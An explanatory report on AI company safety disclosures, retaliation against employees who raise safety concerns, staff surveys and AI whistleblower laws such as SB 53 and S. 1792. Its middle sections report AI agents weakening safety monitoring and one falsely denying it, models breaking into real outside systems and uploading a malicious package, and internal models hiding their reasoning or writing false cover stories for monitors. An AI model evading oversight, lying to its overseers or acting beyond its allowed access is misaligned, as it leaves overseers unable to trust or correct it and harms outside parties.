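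Companies look worse when safety research is defined as work on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues found that most AI companies published little or none of this work, and that even the leading ones published much less than leading universities. The two results are consistent if companies do a lot of technical safety research and rather little on how their products affect society.

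Neither study can detect suppression directly, because both count only published work. The gap would look the same whether a company had blocked fifty papers on misinformation or its researchers had never proposed one. Medicine partly solves this problem by generally requiring sponsors to register clinical trials before they start, so outsiders can find the ones that never led to a publication. A similar register of an AI company's safety studies, with sensitive details removed, would reveal far more than a count of its papers.

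Strauss and colleagues also found that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind. Stricter publication rules could explain the fall, but so could DeepMind's shift from pure research towards building Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, because people who are busy with a product write fewer papers.

### Damaging findings that companies do publish

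The best evidence against widespread suppression is how much unflattering material AI companies release about their own models. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported.

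Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also faulted the models, judging that they had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. One of them had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic published this criticism of its models even though blaming only the configuration error might have better protected its reputation.

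Regulators, competitors and people who may sue can use these reports against the companies, so publishing them is stronger evidence of openness than a general statement of commitment to it. The reports also make it implausible that either company forbids its staff to publish anything alarming about AI.

But some incidents would have been difficult to hide. When an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim may notice, and the developer gains by announcing the breach first. Disclosure can also come late. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not learn of it until September. OpenAI was also less open about what its managers had known than about what its agents had done, and its August reply to Casar left out its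 employees' reported warnings about monitoring.

The subject of a finding may therefore matter as much as how bad it is. A report that a model deceived its testers is alarming, but it also shows that the model is capable and that the company looks for such problems. A finding that the product puts people out of work, harms children or performs worse than a competitor's has no such benefit for the company. The complaints about Google, Meta and OpenAI's economic research mostly concern findings of the second kind. Anthropic is a partial exception, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. But Anthropic can more easily publish a prediction about the whole industry than data on customers who have replaced staff with Claude.

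When publication is voluntary, the company also decides the timing. Google and other developers promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it published no model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google called the release a "preview", although the public could already use the model. It published a simplified six-page model card three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025), and British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust.

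## How common retaliation and fear are

The press does not report on most employees who criticise their company and then go back to work. In 2026 more than a thousand AI company employees took a public position on safety, and no company was reported to have dismissed anyone for it.

### The Pacing the Frontier petition

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a petition titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that their abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them. It argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, so it asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI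 development. It did not call for an immediate slowdown.

The petition had 1,171 signatures within about a day, and the blogger Willison later gave a total of 1,324. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394 in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, which could easily have checked the figure.

Management at both leading companies welcomed the petition. Anthropic posted that it supported a statement signed by its chief executive and several co-founders, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI wrote that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that "the world will need to pace" it. The company said it wanted to join a US-led effort to develop the tools. The next day, Altman said he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's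 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Signing the petition took little courage for most employees because it made a demand of a government and did not accuse any employer. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer both signed, so a junior researcher there may have felt more awkward refusing than signing. Some signers added blunter comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", but Gao was criticizing the whole industry rather than a decision by managers at OpenAI.

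Meta is a better test, because its chief executive disagreed. Huxiu reported that Zuckerberg posted an objection the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was the greater danger. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Meta's director of alignment and risk had both signed. Zhao also wrote publicly that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. There have been no reports that Meta punished either of them. Still, a company will tolerate more from a chief scientist it competed hard to hire than from an engineer it could quickly replace.

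Some of the best evidence that OpenAI tolerated dissent comes from people it dismissed. Korbak and colleagues wrote that, until their dismissals in October, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" and that the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They had a reason to describe the company's past favourably, since they were arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its own norms. But they could have made the more damaging accusation that it had always silenced people, and they did not. If they are right that the dismissals changed the atmosphere, the July signatures are little evidence of how safe OpenAI's employees felt by November.

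### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused them of racing towards AI that could improve itself. The posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) credited him with three years at Anthropic, but he had been there for four months and had spent most of the three years at OpenAI.

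Several people still at Anthropic backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that this "could happen in the next few years" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

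Anthropic's leaders did not dispute the warning. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan under which the company would keep building. They disagree about what a company that believes in the danger should do. Coxon left the industry, while Amodei has long argued that a cautious company should remain among the leading developers because otherwise less cautious ones will lead without it.

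Little is public about Coxon's exit terms apart from the equity he gave up. He left two months before any of it would have vested, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He attacked the company on the day he resigned, so he either had no non-disparagement clause or ignored one. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to stop him. McCandlish had said in 2024 that the company was removing such clauses from its standard agreements.

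Coxon went on speaking. The speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, invited him to a hearing on 5 October about a package of AI bills, and he confirmed that he would testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Anthropic was due to send Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI division, which had not replied.

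A resignation is not in itself evidence of retaliation, because retaliation is something the employer does. Lists of AI whistleblowers nevertheless tend to put people who resigned next to people whose employer dismissed them. Newspapers often call Coxon a whistleblower, but his complaint was about how the two companies build AI. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He was accusing the companies of recklessness, which would be equally serious however his managers had treated him. Leike's and Brundage's departures from OpenAI are also not in themselves evidence of retaliation.

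A resignation counts as retaliation only if the employer forced it, but it can also be a sign of fear. If employees regularly wait until their last day to criticise a company, they may believe that speaking earlier would have been unsafe. They may also have stayed quiet out of loyalty or changed their minds late, and readers can seldom tell which from a public post.

Hubinger and Marks are better evidence of tolerance than Coxon, because they stayed. Axios still referred to Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead in late November. However, he was a senior specialist agreeing with a view that his chief executive endorsed within days, while tens of millions of people were watching. Punishing him would have been absurd and would have hurt Anthropic. A junior employee would face a different risk if they wrote that a particular launch was reckless when Amodei thought it was safe and no journalist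 was paying attention. No public case shows how Anthropic would respond to that.

### What staff say only anonymously

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported on interviews with more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the internal models could be released safely. The models had reportedly been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

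OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply contradicts the sources' description of the models.

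Comparing this article with the September posts shows roughly what employees will say under their own names and what they will say only anonymously. Anthropic researchers were willing to say publicly that AI might kill everyone. Mills's sources spoke anonymously when they described how specific unreleased models had behaved in tests and said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Several of them also thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

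Employees who disclose test results on an unreleased model may have reasons other than fear of reprisal to stay anonymous. The results are confidential, so publishing them would break an NDA even if the company welcomed criticism. The remarks about executives reveal no technical secret, so people who make them anonymously are more likely to be worried about a manager's reaction. However, many companies forbid staff to talk to reporters about anything without permission, and that rule alone would be enough reason to stay anonymous.

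The article does not show how widespread these opinions are. "Many employees" is the sources' estimate, some of the sources were outside the two companies, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Two dozen people would also be a small share of the staff, but that is a large number of sources for a story about company secrets, especially one published less than two months after OpenAI dismissed three researchers over sensitive information.

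In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a US government-commissioned report whose co-author said the level of concern among lab employees was "difficult to overstate". Insiders may be shifting from public to anonymous disclosure. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has documented six people from AI and large technology companies who raised concerns publicly. It also looked for insiders who had spoken anonymously through journalists in the previous twelve months, and concluded that such disclosures were now "far outpacing" public ones.

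That trend is consistent with growing fear, but also with growing interest from journalists. In 2024, few newspapers had a reporter who knew whom to call at an AI company, but by late 2026 most large ones did.

### Surveys of AI company staff

A survey could in principle measure fear much better than newspaper reporting can. The most relevant survey is AIWI's, which it designed with Coventry University and which the university's ethics board approved. AIWI invites any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to take part. The core questionnaire takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover whether employees know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist for reporting them. AIWI plans to publish a report but has not yet released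 results.

The survey's method shows how hard it is to verify respondents while protecting them. AIWI makes every question optional, including the name of the employer, so it cannot simply check that people work where they say they do. Instead, it controls how people reach the survey, asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and later searches for contradictory responses. It also promises "no metadata collection" in one place but says in another that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may be compatible if the monitoring cannot identify anyone, but the apparent contradiction might still deter cautious employees from responding.

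*Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on conversations with current and former insiders. It reports that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures directly. Another expected that using the official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. If that fear is typical, a count of dismissed critics would miss most of the retaliation employees fear.

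The most widely quoted figure comes from a weaker source, a survey by the marketing firm Movchan Agency. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October 2026 that 82 per cent of AI workers in the survey said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Fifty-four per cent had done so more than once. Of the silent workers, 42 per cent cited fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity.

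The headline on this result was about safety, but the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy together. The 82 per cent who had stayed silent would include an engineer who once decided not to tell a vice-president that a demonstration exaggerated the product, as well as one who kept quiet about a model that could help make a weapon. "AI workers" is also a broad term that could cover people at hundreds of firms with no frontier model. Only those who had stayed silent gave reasons, so the share of all respondents who feared blacklisting is 42 per cent of 82 per cent, or about 34 per cent.

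HRreview's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation* describes a survey of ordinary office workers who use AI tools, run by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. Three in ten said they did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour at work. The wording differs too much for a direct comparison with the Movchan survey, but the result suggests that some fear of speaking up exists outside AI companies too. Showing that AI companies are unusual would require asking their staff and similar people elsewhere the same question.

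Any voluntary survey can also overstate or understate fear, because frightened employees may be more or less likely than others to answer. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 (20 per cent) are afraid to raise concerns, and a whistleblowing charity advertises a survey. If half of the frightened employees answer because the subject matters to them, along with a tenth of the others, the charity receives 100 answers from frightened people and 80 from the rest, and reports that 56 per cent are afraid. If the frightened employees distrust the link and only one in twenty of them answers, while a tenth of the others still do, it receives 10 answers from frightened people and 80 from the rest, and reports 11 per cent.

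Collecting more responses would not remove this bias. A better survey would choose employees at random from a complete staff list, have an outside body collect the answers, and follow up with people who did not reply. Only the companies have those lists. They already survey their staff regularly, so they could add a question about fear of reprisal and publish the result, although employees may not believe that a survey run by their employer is anonymous.

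### What happened to whistleblowers in other industries

Economists have long studied retaliation in ordinary corporate fraud cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who first exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17 per cent, more than the SEC or the companies' auditors. Of the employees whose names were public, 82 per cent said that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly as a result.

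The 82 per cent figure describes fewer than 37 people, though it is often quoted as the rate of retaliation against all whistleblowers. Employees exposed about 37 of the 216 cases (17 per cent), and the figure leaves out those who kept their names secret. All of the cases were large enough to become public scandals, so the sample has the same bias as Beri and Baker's. The figure also relies on the whistleblowers' allegations, which some of their employers would have disputed.

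The same study contains indirect evidence that employees stay silent about fraud. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where federal law can give an informant a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in industries where such rewards were not generally available. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but a gap this wide suggests that many employees elsewhere knew about a fraud and decided that reporting it was not worth it.

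Large workplace surveys avoid the bias towards scandals by questioning ordinary employees. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association of corporate ethics officers, asks thousands of workers whether they have seen misconduct, whether they reported it and whether they suffered for it. In its *Global Business Ethics Survey* published in 2021, 79 per cent of the American workers who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44 per cent in 2017 and about a fifth in 2013.

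Reported retaliation in the United States rose almost fourfold in seven years, but actual retaliation is very unlikely to have risen that much. Some of the rise may be real, since the last survey took place during the pandemic, but changes in who answered and how they understood the question probably explain a good part of it. The survey also defines retaliation broadly, including being ignored by colleagues or a supervisor, which is unpleasant and can damage a career but is much less severe than dismissal.

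An older government survey had a stronger design. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' employment appeals, sent questionnaires to about 72,000 federal employees chosen from personnel records, and around 42,000 replied. Its report *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) found that about a third of those who had reported wrongdoing, and believed they had been identified as the source, had experienced reprisals or threats of them. This share is far below 82 per cent, mainly because it includes people whose reports never became famous. It excludes people whose identity stayed secret, who would be harder to punish. The survey also missed anyone the government had already driven out, because it covered only current employees.

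None of these rates applies directly to AI companies. Much of what worries safety researchers is lawful, unlike fraud, so an AI company that retaliates often faces less legal risk. Researchers are paid partly to find faults, and a manager who hears criticism every week will usually treat it as routine. Someone who can train a frontier model can also find another job quickly, so dismissal is less frightening and the company is more reluctant to lose them.

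However, other features of the industry make employees more vulnerable to retaliation. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models and their senior staff know one another, so a reputation for disloyalty could follow a researcher to every possible employer. Much of an employee's wealth may be in unsold equity. At-will employees also lack the civil service protections that federal workers have. It is reasonable to guess that retaliation is still less common against AI safety researchers than against people who expose fraud, but nobody has the data to confirm it.

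### Why nobody can calculate a retaliation rate

A company's retaliation rate is the share of its critics whom it punished. Newspaper reports give a rough count of the critics punished, but no public source gives the total number of critics for any AI company.

Suppose an AI company dismissed six employees who had criticised its safety work, and the press reported all six cases. If 50 employees had criticised that work, the company dismissed 12 per cent of its critics. If 600 had, it dismissed 1 per cent. The company looks dangerous to critics in the first case and fairly tolerant in the second, but an outsider reading the news stories could not tell which was true.

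Estimating how common retaliation is requires comparing the dismissal rate among critics with the rate among other employees, because companies also dismiss people who have never criticised anything. Suppose a company dismissed six critics and 1 per cent of its other employees over the same period. With 600 critics, we would expect six dismissals even if criticism made no difference. With 50 critics, we would expect only 0.5, so critics were twelve times as likely as their colleagues to be dismissed.

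The numerator is uncertain too. If five of the six had leaked trade secrets, and the company would have dismissed anyone for that, it retaliated against one person, which is 2 per cent of 50 critics or 0.17 per cent of 600. If it retaliated against all six, and four more victims left quietly with settlements, the total is ten, which is 20 per cent or 1.7 per cent. The estimates therefore range from 0.17 to 20 per cent, a factor of 120, and they leave out anyone who received a bad review or lost access to a project.

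The number of petition signers is not a good substitute for the missing total. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and 394 of its employees signed the petition. Three is about 0.8 per cent of 394, but that percentage would not show how common retaliation is even if all three researchers had signed. Their dispute with OpenAI was about private messages, an edited proposal and an executive's email, not about the petition, which the chief scientist had also signed. Employees who objected to a specific launch in a private meeting would be a more suitable comparison group, but only the company could count them.

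AI companies do not always dismiss employees for open criticism. Hubinger and Marks at Anthropic and Jones at Microsoft all kept their jobs. Fear is common enough that a reporter found two dozen people who would discuss unreleased models only anonymously, but public evidence does not show whether it affects a tenth of safety staff or most of them.

AI companies could help establish how common retaliation is without revealing secrets. Each could count the employees who raised a safety concern through formal channels in a given year and report how many had left, missed a promotion or moved to another team within twelve months, alongside the same figures for colleagues of similar rank. This comparison would miss criticism made in meetings or over lunch, and a small company might have too few cases to publish without identifying people. At a company with several thousand employees, it would probably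 be the best single measure available.

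## Whistleblower laws written for AI

An AI company can lawfully train and use a model that its safety staff consider dangerous. An employee who warns about the model may have little protection, because most American whistleblower laws cover private-sector workers only when they report a suspected violation.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. They think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who noticed beforehand that a model could escape from its test environment and told a government agency. A federal statute protects people who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they are government employees.

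Legislators can deal with this in two ways, and California has used both. They can protect employees who warn of a danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. They can also require companies to manage the danger, so that ignoring it becomes a violation that employees can report.

### Who is covered by California's SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have regulated models costing at least $100 million to train. An analysis for the California State Assembly opened with a passage from the *Right to Warn* letter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but a year later he signed a narrower one by the same senator, Scott Wiener. That law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026, and its protections for employees are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code.

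The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law bars all frontier developers from retaliating against their safety staff, but requires only large ones to run an anonymous reporting channel.

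SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by a model that has escaped control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A researcher who tests models for such behaviour clearly qualifies. An engineer like Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not, even if he saw the same test results. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

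Other employees still benefit from SB 53 indirectly. Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, lets any employee report a violation of the law, and SB 53 added several new legal requirements. For example, a frontier developer may not make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. A pretraining engineer who sees the company ignoring its framework can report that under section 1102.5. If the engineer instead thinks the framework is far too weak, neither law clearly protects the complaint.

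### How large the danger must be

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's transparency and safety rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

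The test leaves out many serious problems. A chatbot that drove a hundred users to self-harm in separate conversations would not meet it, nor would one that put a million people out of work. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage. Jones's complaint about violent and sexual images at Microsoft and Beiermeister's objection to sexual content in ChatGPT would also have failed the test.

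The threshold is based more on the size of the possible harm than on its probability. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and does not have to wait for a disaster or show that one is likely. But the danger must also be "specific and substantial", and no court is known to have decided whether a 1 per cent chance of a thousand deaths would qualify.

Reporting a violation is often easier, because no minimum harm applies. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in might have struggled to show that they foresaw $1 billion in damage. But SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. If OpenAI was not following its framework, a covered employee could have reported that without having to show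 any likely harm.

### Whom an employee can tell

SB 53 protects a report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The last category may exclude a company lawyer who has the power to investigate, because employees are covered only if their job involves the risk of critical safety incidents.

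SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but does not list that office among the protected recipients of whistleblower reports. A safety researcher who reported to that office instead of the Attorney General might have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers only suspected legal violations. SB 53 does not protect reports to journalists or third-party evaluators.

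A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. An NDA therefore cannot prevent a researcher from giving the Attorney General an alarming test result. Section 1107.1 lacks the trade-secret exception that limits section 1102.5. The legislature instead tried to protect secrets after the state receives them. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing the reports with other parts of government.

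This is a sensible compromise. An exception for trade secrets would let a company object to almost any technical report, and an employee who had to remove everything sensitive might also remove the evidence. But the company has to trust the state to keep its documents safe.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

A large developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report these dangers and violations anonymously. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone accused in a report.

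These rules make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning, but the details of an anonymous report may still reveal who wrote it. If only four people ran a test, a manager who reads about the result will suspect those four. An employee may use the channel if they honestly believe the danger exists, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they also had reasonable cause. An employee who sincerely reports a danger without reasonable cause could therefore have no protection under SB 53 if the company identified them.

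The burdens of proof in court are the same as under section 1102.5. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and SB 53 keeps every other remedy available under state law.

SB 53's most useful remedy may be the temporary injunction. An employee who shows reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated can ask a judge to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. For a researcher, getting back to work within weeks could matter more than compensation years later, when the model in question is obsolete. The injunction does not prevent the company from dismissing the researcher for unrelated misconduct.

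The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its framework. This penalty does not cover retaliation, so an employee who wants to hold the company liable for it will usually have to sue, which takes money and patience.

No employee is publicly known to have sued under section 1107.1 since it took effect. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish annual reports on employees' disclosures, which will be the best official evidence of the section's use. The figures will be anonymous and combined, so they may not show which companies the disclosures concerned. A low number could mean either that employees saw few dangers or that they did not trust the process.

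Korbak, Balesni and Wang probably had jobs that SB 53 covers, but talking to outside evaluators and opening an email are not protected reports. Balesni may have the best argument of the three because he sent executives a proposal, but he would have to show that it disclosed a specific danger as large as the law requires and that it contributed to his dismissal.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It gives their employees no new right to sue for retaliation and does not require an anonymous reporting channel. An early draft protected employees' disclosures, but the legislature removed that section before passing the bill.

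The omission matters less than it would in most states, because section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The conduct behind the danger does not have to be illegal, and the danger does not have to threaten 50 people. The section covers staff in any job, former employees and independent contractors. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes regulators, prosecutors and legislators. Before going to a public body, they must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with exceptions such as a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence. A successful claimant can win reinstatement, lost pay and, if the retaliation was malicious or wilful, punitive damages.

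Since 2025, Illinois has had a rule similar to New York's, though Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states. The Illinois Whistleblower Act protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. These rights don't depend on SB 315, the Illinois law on frontier developers that takes effect at the start of 2027. SB 315 will expand what employees can report, because breaching its safety duties will violate state law.

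A pretraining engineer in New York or Illinois may therefore have a stronger claim than one in San Francisco, even though SB 53 is the better-known law.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law could give employees the same protection in every state. Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with support from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. The Senate bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not their jobs involve safety, and applies to employers of any size.

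The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system. Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about the theft of OpenAI's model weights is this kind of report. The second can be any violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

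This last part refers to the company's failure to respond to a danger, though supporters usually describe it as protecting warnings about danger. If an engineer told a regulator about a dangerous capability before any manager had heard of it, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. A court might answer that the engineer reasonably expected managers to ignore the problem, but Congress could avoid the argument by protecting reports of the danger itself.

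Under the bill, an employee could report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. It also protects employees who give evidence to an official investigation. Like SB 53, it does not protect disclosures to the press or to private evaluators.

The ban on retaliation covers threats, harassment and blacklisting as well as dismissal, and it still applies after the person has left. This could matter in an industry with so few leading companies, although it would be hard to prove that one company warned another about a former employee.

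As under Sarbanes-Oxley, a claim would start at the Labor Department and could move to federal court after 180 days without a final decision. The employee could then ask for a jury. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay, interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Someone earning $500,000 who was out of work for a year would receive $1 million before interest. A court would have to decide how to treat lost equity, which may be worth more than the salary.

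Under the bill, workers would have only 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, which they must do before they can sue. The bill borrows the procedure for these complaints from an aviation safety law. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary by a company that tracks legislation, states that workers would generally have six years from the retaliation to file, or three from when they learned the facts, and never more than ten, but the bill applies those limits to lawsuits. An employee who spent four months negotiating with the company might miss the first deadline.

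No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and employers could not require arbitration first. That would help people in Kim's position, whose claims might otherwise never reach a public court.

### The case for the federal bill and the objections to it

In a letter supporting the bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote that insiders had often been the first to warn about risky technology, including conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Congress has to learn about such conduct before it can ban it, but a law that protects only reports of illegal conduct would not protect the employees who report it.

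Sayidali and colleagues also argue that Congress has usually acted too late. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. They think the exit contracts and disputed dismissals at AI companies already show how they can keep staff quiet. Even if the companies were right about every dismissal, an employee with a valid concern could still be afraid to report it, and the bill would give them some assurance.

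Companies have good reason to worry about their secrets. A useful report about the risk of model theft may describe exactly how to steal the model, and the bill would protect an employee who sent that description to any of the 535 members of Congress. Unlike SB 53, the bill has no rules for how recipients handle what they receive. It also does not create a secure channel or limit access to staff who need the information.

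Supporters can reply that the bill protects only "lawful" acts and only reports made to officials or people inside the company, so it would not protect someone who hacked a colleague's account or published the file. Federal agency employees can also go to prison for disclosing trade secrets without authority.

But the bill also leaves employees at risk of trade-secret lawsuits. Existing federal law protects a person from trade-secret claims if they confidentially give a secret to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protection may not cover a report about a model that is dangerous but legal. A researcher could then keep their job under the new act and still be sued over the document they shared. Congress could solve both problems by naming a secure office to receive technical files and protecting anyone who uses it from trade-secret claims.

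A second objection is that the bill is too broad. Its definition of AI includes almost any software that learns from data, apart from common products such as word processors. If a supermarket used scheduling software to break federal wage law, that could count as an AI violation. Supporters might welcome this breadth, since hospitals and banks can also use AI dangerously. But a bill meant for a few AI companies could become a general employment law, which would give many more employers a reason to oppose it.

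Employers can also complain that terms such as "substantial and specific danger" are vague. Sayidali and colleagues answer that judges have applied this phrase in federal employees' cases for decades. Judges have less experience with AI, however, and experts disagree about which models are dangerous. The bill addresses this by protecting employees whose belief was reasonable. This is a fair test for deciding who keeps their job, but a successful claim would not show that the employee was right about the model.

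Another risk is that poor performers will report something to avoid dismissal, as some players did in the laboratory game studied by Mechtenberg and colleagues. The bill would let an employer defend itself with strong evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A company that keeps honest performance records should meet that standard, though it would still have to pay for the lawsuit.

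Little of the opposition has been public. Legisletter lists one organisation lobbying on the bill, the software industry group BSA, which has eight filings, but does not give the group's position. In California, TechNet and other industry groups opposed SB 53 unless the legislature changed it, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. According to the analysis, some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments.

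### What Congress has done

By June 2026, Legisletter had recorded no action on S. 1792 since the day Grassley introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it. That month Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections.

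In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill over an unrelated issue, the Trump administration's conduct of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The House passed its own version a week later.

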